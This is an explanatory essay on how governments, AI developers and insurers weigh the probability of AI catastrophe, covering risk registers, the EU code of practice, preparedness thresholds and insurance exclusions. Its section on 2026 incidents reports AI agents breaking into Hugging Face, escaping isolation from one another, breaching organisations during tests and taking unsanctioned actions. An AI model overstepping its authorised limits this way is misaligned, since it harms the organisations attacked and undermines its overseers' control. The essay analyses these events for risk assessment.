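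## How governments, developers and insurers have decided about AI

Few of the official documents behind decisions about AI in 2025 and 2026 include a probability of catastrophe. Some institutions explain why they left it out. For the rest, readers can only infer from their decisions how much weight they gave such estimates.

### The British risk register

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is a public list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country, from floods to terrorist attacks, and it explains how officials score each one for likelihood. They start by describing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the emergency that is still plausible after they exclude the very unlikely ones. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five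 years. For attacks, the period is two years, and they consider what attackers intend, what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are. Officials then convert the percentage to a score from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table convert it to a yearly risk.

| Score | Chance in the period | Accidents and natural hazards, per year | Attacks, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
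| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

The government uses one scale for both kinds of risk so that readers can compare them directly. But it assesses attacks over a shorter period than accidents, so an attack with a 5% chance is about two and a half times as likely in any one year as an accident with a 5% chance.

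The UK government scores possible emergencies even when they have no precedent. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5–25% and gives it the highest impact score. Officials also score a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new edition includes a score for a hypothetical cyber attack that leaves a water company unable to see or control its own systems.

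The UK government gives AI itself no likelihood score. It classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it separately, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* justifies this by saying that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective".

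This reason applies better to some of AI's effects than to others. The analysis covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation and an arms race, all of which could build up over years. It also mentions that someone might use AI to design a biological weapon. An epidemic started that way would be a sudden event like those in the register, and a loss of control over an AI system might be too. The government does not say that AI is too new to score, and that argument would be hard to reconcile with its decision to score a nuclear miscalculation.

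In February 2026, a Cabinet Office minister was asked in Parliament whether the next register would fill this gap by including scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He did not say in his written answer, but replied that the register already refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department has a separate AI risk register that does include such scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The guide to the July 2026 edition still lists AI as a chronic risk. A science minister was also asked that February whether current risk models for the most advanced AI are good enough, and pointed to the work of the government's AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

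AI affects the register indirectly. Whenever officials update the register, those responsible for each sudden risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with that risk and make it worse. The guide's example is cyber attacks, which AI can automate and speed up. This resembles starting from a base rate and adding the effect of AI. But the published score covers the attack as a whole, so readers can't tell how much AI added to it.

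A rough conversion to the government's scale would give the superforecasters' 0.1% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 a score of 1 and the experts' 0.3% a score of 2. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities would score 4, the same as a pandemic, because that panel used a much less demanding definition of "catastrophic".

The register's impact scale stops at 5, the score officials give to a national power outage. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would also score 5, so anyone who ranked risks by impact and likelihood would place it below a slightly more likely power failure. The register also discounts very unlikely versions of each emergency, and those versions may account for most of the expected harm from AI. These choices suit the register's purpose of helping emergency planners prepare, but they make it a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing the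 worst outcomes.

The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. Stockpiles and trained response teams would be useful after an AI disaster even if nobody had estimated its probability. For longer-term policy, officials have written five scenarios for AI in 2030, the first a "slow burn". Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* quotes an ambition for departments to use them as a shared baseline. A department can check whether a policy would hold up in all five without deciding how likely each one is. But if the policy works in four and fails badly in the fifth, the department does need to consider probabilities.

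### Asteroids, volcanoes and AI in one American assessment

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of the worst risks of the next 30 years. Pielke Jr., in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the Act's definition of a global catastrophic risk, which covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress named six hazards, and the department asked a research centre run by RAND to study them. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, describe their likelihoods in very different ways. Four of the six are enough to show the contrast:

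| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years |
| Asteroid about 300 m wide | Once in about 100,000 years |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to above 80% |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

The figures for asteroids and volcanoes are base rates. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the latest 26,000 years ago in New Zealand, and erosion has probably destroyed traces of others.

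Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not centring their assessment on probabilities. The first is the lack of evidence. They describe AI as entirely novel and expect even a structured survey of experts to fall short for so new a risk, so they would have little confidence in a probability from any source. The second is that the six hazards come from such different processes that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they ask the same questions about each hazard: how it could happen, what it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is.

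They also warn readers not to treat low confidence in an estimate as a sign that the probability is low. An official could easily make this mistake when one row of a table has a number and the next has only words.

Willis and colleagues' treatment of nuclear war seems inconsistent with their treatment of AI. They say that the probability of nuclear war is not knowable, yet they report the range of published estimates. They could have done the same for AI, since the 2022 tournament had already produced medians of 2.13% and 12% for a catastrophe by 2100. Scientists know far more about nuclear weapons than about AI, but much of that knowledge is about the weapons' effects rather than how likely anyone is to use them.

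A numerical estimate might have helped officials compare AI with volcanoes. A supereruption that happens once in 15,000 years has about a 0.16% chance of happening in the 24 years to 2050. The superforecasters, who are the less worried group, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%. An official who gave their estimate a weight of only 0.2, and put the rest on a probability of zero, would get 0.18%, slightly higher than the figure for the volcano. The two events are not equally harmful, and nobody knows how many people a supereruption would kill. But an official who takes supervolcanoes seriously would have to give the superforecasters even less weight to treat AI as the less likely disaster.

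Leaving the likelihood open also affects the advice. For most of the hazards, Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to and recover from a disaster, such as storing food or evacuating people. For AI they write "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. They recommend that governments write plans for risks where the evidence is good enough, so for AI, research comes first.

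Their suggestions for preventing an AI catastrophe range from monitoring AI systems after release, and keeping the ability to withdraw them, to pausing development until safety protocols exist. Monitoring is a small enough burden to justify at almost any probability of catastrophe. A pause could be a very large burden, and it is difficult to see how an official could choose or reject one without at least a rough idea of the risk.

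Willis and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" more narrowly than Lohn does, to mean uncertainty about what cannot be known. They use "aleatory", which normally refers to chance variation, for uncertainty that evidence could describe.

### A warning and a voluntary accord

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere to discuss AI misuse, loss of control and the warning signs that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. They also looked for "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking however likely the danger is. Policymakers who chose only such actions, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would give no weight to estimates of catastrophe.

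On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, which suggests that he considers strict rules very costly. The more a safety measure costs, the more probable a catastrophe must be to justify it, so two officials who agree about the risk can still disagree about regulation. Trump's vow therefore doesn't show that his administration thinks a catastrophe is very improbable.

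### What the European Union asks developers to estimate

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The requirement currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which include all of today's leading ones, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the British or American documents to requiring an estimate of risk.

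A developer first lists the risks its model could pose and writes scenarios for each. It then gathers background information, including records of past incidents and forecasts of general trends. Next, it tests the model and estimates the risk. Before releasing the model, it compares this estimate with criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits companies to base the decision to proceed on this comparison.

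The developers set the criteria themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must do so in advance, which stops them from relaxing the limit just before a release. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says they must also allow a safety margin for gaps in their tests and for the chance that someone gets round the safeguards. This margin has a similar purpose to Ord and colleagues' correction for arguments that may be flawed.

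NASA's experience suggests a weakness in this arrangement. Its officials presented their safety target for the Shuttle as an estimate of the actual risk, and the code similarly lets one company both set the limit and judge whether it has met it. A developer can even change its criteria between releases, but it must record how and why and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

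The code also requires a forecast that the regulator can later check. Developers divide each risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do, and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They must state their assumptions, but may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies. If a company repeatedly reaches a tier a year earlier than it forecast, the AI Office has good reason to doubt its other forecasts.

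Developers cannot treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. Samwald and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to risks that science cannot yet assess fully, and ask developers to extrapolate from the current pace of research and adoption when they look for such risks. Developers will often have to use the most advanced methods available unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule the risk out. They must also review their safety framework after a serious incident or near miss that suggests their risks are unacceptable, even if it involved another company's similar model. The developer then decides how far to raise its risk estimate.

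Governments also receive a shared scientific review, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 30 countries support. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes growing concerns in the report about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber attacks. The report expresses uncertainty mostly in words. It describes what current systems can do, how good the evidence is and where experts disagree, but does not combine these into one probability of catastrophe. It calls the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may choose measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

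The report does not average the estimates of experts who disagree. An average would be falsely precise, but without one readers have to come up with their own estimate. The report records that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

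OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, has two main levels of dangerous ability. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must add safeguards even while developing it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

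In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber attacks, as a precaution, according to the system card published with the model. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that a newer model, Astra, was Critical, and Reuters reported that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, more than three weeks after the rule had first changed what the company did.

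Two developers might both think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. One adds safeguards only if the ability is more likely than not, so it adds none. The other adds safeguards unless it can rule the ability out, and 5% is too high for that. If safeguards cost $10 million and a dangerous model without them would do $10 billion of harm on average, safeguards are worth buying at any probability above 0.1%. The second developer's rule is much closer to this threshold.

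OpenAI has not tied "cannot rule out" to a percentage, so outsiders can't tell whether ruling something out requires a probability below 5% or below 0.01%. Two teams inside the company might also apply the phrase differently.

Under the rule, a short clean record counts for little. If a model fails at a difficult attack in all of 100 tests, the testers can rule out only success rates above about 3%. The same limit applies to 100 releases without a catastrophe. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and even then the result would apply only to similar attacks and to attackers no better than the testers at getting the most out of the model. The fact that no earlier model has caused a cyber catastrophe counts for even less, because the rule concerns what the new model can do, and the earlier models were weaker.

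This is a reasonable way to treat a new hazard, but it makes a label hard to remove. Nobody can test every attack, so a cautious developer might never rule the ability out and would have to keep paying for safeguards even if the model were harmless. A less cautious developer could rule it out after a few easy tests. Ideally, a developer would state before testing what result would rule the ability out.

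Deciding that a model may be dangerous is also different from deciding not to release it. OpenAI began to provide Astra to selected customers two days after calling it Critical, and the version for the public refuses advanced requests about cyber attacks. The risk after release is roughly:

chance that the model has the ability × chance that safeguards fail × chance that this leads to severe harm

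Once OpenAI had declared Astra Critical, the first of these probabilities was effectively 1, so the decision to release it depended on the other two. Applying the standard "we cannot rule it out" to those would have prevented release, since no safeguard is certain to work. The release implies that OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not reveal what probability, if any, the company had in mind.

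Anthropic has described the remaining risk in words. In its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage, the company considered whether its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". This is a judgement of overall risk, while OpenAI's levels describe abilities, so the two are not directly comparable. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

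Both statements about Mythos 5 can be true, because a model can help a great deal and still fall short of a threshold. The phrase "very low" is a bigger problem when it has to be compared with a base rate. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. NASA's engineers and managers differed by about that much in their estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. Anthropic could keep the phrase and add a numerical range.

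### The incidents of 2026 as a record

Until 2026, people who worried about AI systems acting against instructions relied heavily on arguments and artificial tests, but they can now examine real events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

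These are precursor events, and OpenAI responded to them differently from the NASA officials who took damaged O-rings as evidence of a safety margin. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a later version of Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In both cases, the reported reason was what the systems had done. The published accounts don't show whether estimates of catastrophe also influenced the company.

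Incidents alone do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many times AI agents did similar work without trouble. In tests where the total was known, the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. With so few runs, the 95% range is about 4% to 15%.

The 8.2% is not the rate at which AI systems misbehave in ordinary use. The testers gave the systems internet access and switched off the safety classifiers, which are programs that watch for dangerous activity and block it. Test tasks also differ from the work that customers usually ask for, and an action can be unsanctioned without harming anybody. To get from the test result to a yearly number of catastrophes, an official would have to multiply:

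runs per year × share with unsanctioned actions × share that safeguards miss × share of those that end in catastrophe

Suppose there are a billion runs a year and safeguards miss one unsanctioned action in 50. Both figures are invented, and the example generously assumes that the 8.2% test rate applies to ordinary use. About 1.6 million unsanctioned actions would then get through each year. If one in a trillion of them ended in catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 600,000. If one in 100 million did, the risk would be about 1 in 60. The institute's tests don't measure this share, which affects the risk far more than whether the true test rate is 4% or 15%.

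American nuclear regulators have a more systematic way to use precursors. When something goes wrong at a reactor, they estimate the chance that it would have led to a damaged core if the remaining protections had also failed, and then add up these chances across all such events:

yearly rate = sum of each event's chance of becoming a catastrophe / years of record

If one year had three events, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the estimated rate would be 0.03% a year. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, it would be 3%. Reactor engineers know which pumps and valves were still working and how often they fail. For the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it is much less clear what kept the attack from becoming far worse, or whether it realistically could have.

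The trend in such a record may also mislead. Reported incidents could become more frequent because AI systems are more dangerous, or because companies run more of them, look harder for incidents, or disclose more. A regulator could separate these explanations by collecting the number of runs as well as incidents and keeping test conditions the same across models. Recording which safeguard stopped each incident would also help, since an attack stopped by the last safeguard is more worrying than one stopped by the first.

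### Insurers can refuse to sell

Insurers have to set a price to cover AI, and several have preferred not to offer that cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims connected with AI. Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

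An underwriter at the insurer Mosaic told the Financial Times that AI models were too much of a "black box". Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 0.1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error, its expected cost is $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the insurer will usually pay about ten claims a year and very rarely more than 20. If all the customers use the same model, and it fails for all of them at once or not at all, the insurer will pay $10 billion in about one year in a thousand and nothing in the other years. The expected cost is the same, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

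So an exclusion does not show that an insurer thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. Underwriters in the experiments usually responded to an uncertain probability by charging a higher price. An insurer might refuse to cover losses that could all happen together even if it knew the probability exactly.

Some companies do sell limited cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offered up to $50 million of cover for damage caused by AI agents. Both check a customer's system before insuring it, so they have some evidence about that system as well as about similar ones. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure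 was much lower.

The premiums are mostly private. If they were public, officials could use them to make a rough estimate of the probability of a payout. For example, an insurer that charges $1 million for a policy that pays $50 million breaks even, before expenses and profit, if the chance of a full payout is 2% a year. Such estimates would be useful evidence about ordinary failures, because insurers lose money when they get the probability wrong.

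The price of an AI developer's $50 million liability policy would be almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because the insurer would pay the same amount whether the damage was $50 million or $1 trillion. If a $1 trillion catastrophe had a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, its expected cost would be $1 billion, but it would add only $50,000 to the expected cost of the policy. The developer's other assets might cover a little more of the damage. The victims would bear most of the rest, unless a government decided to compensate them.
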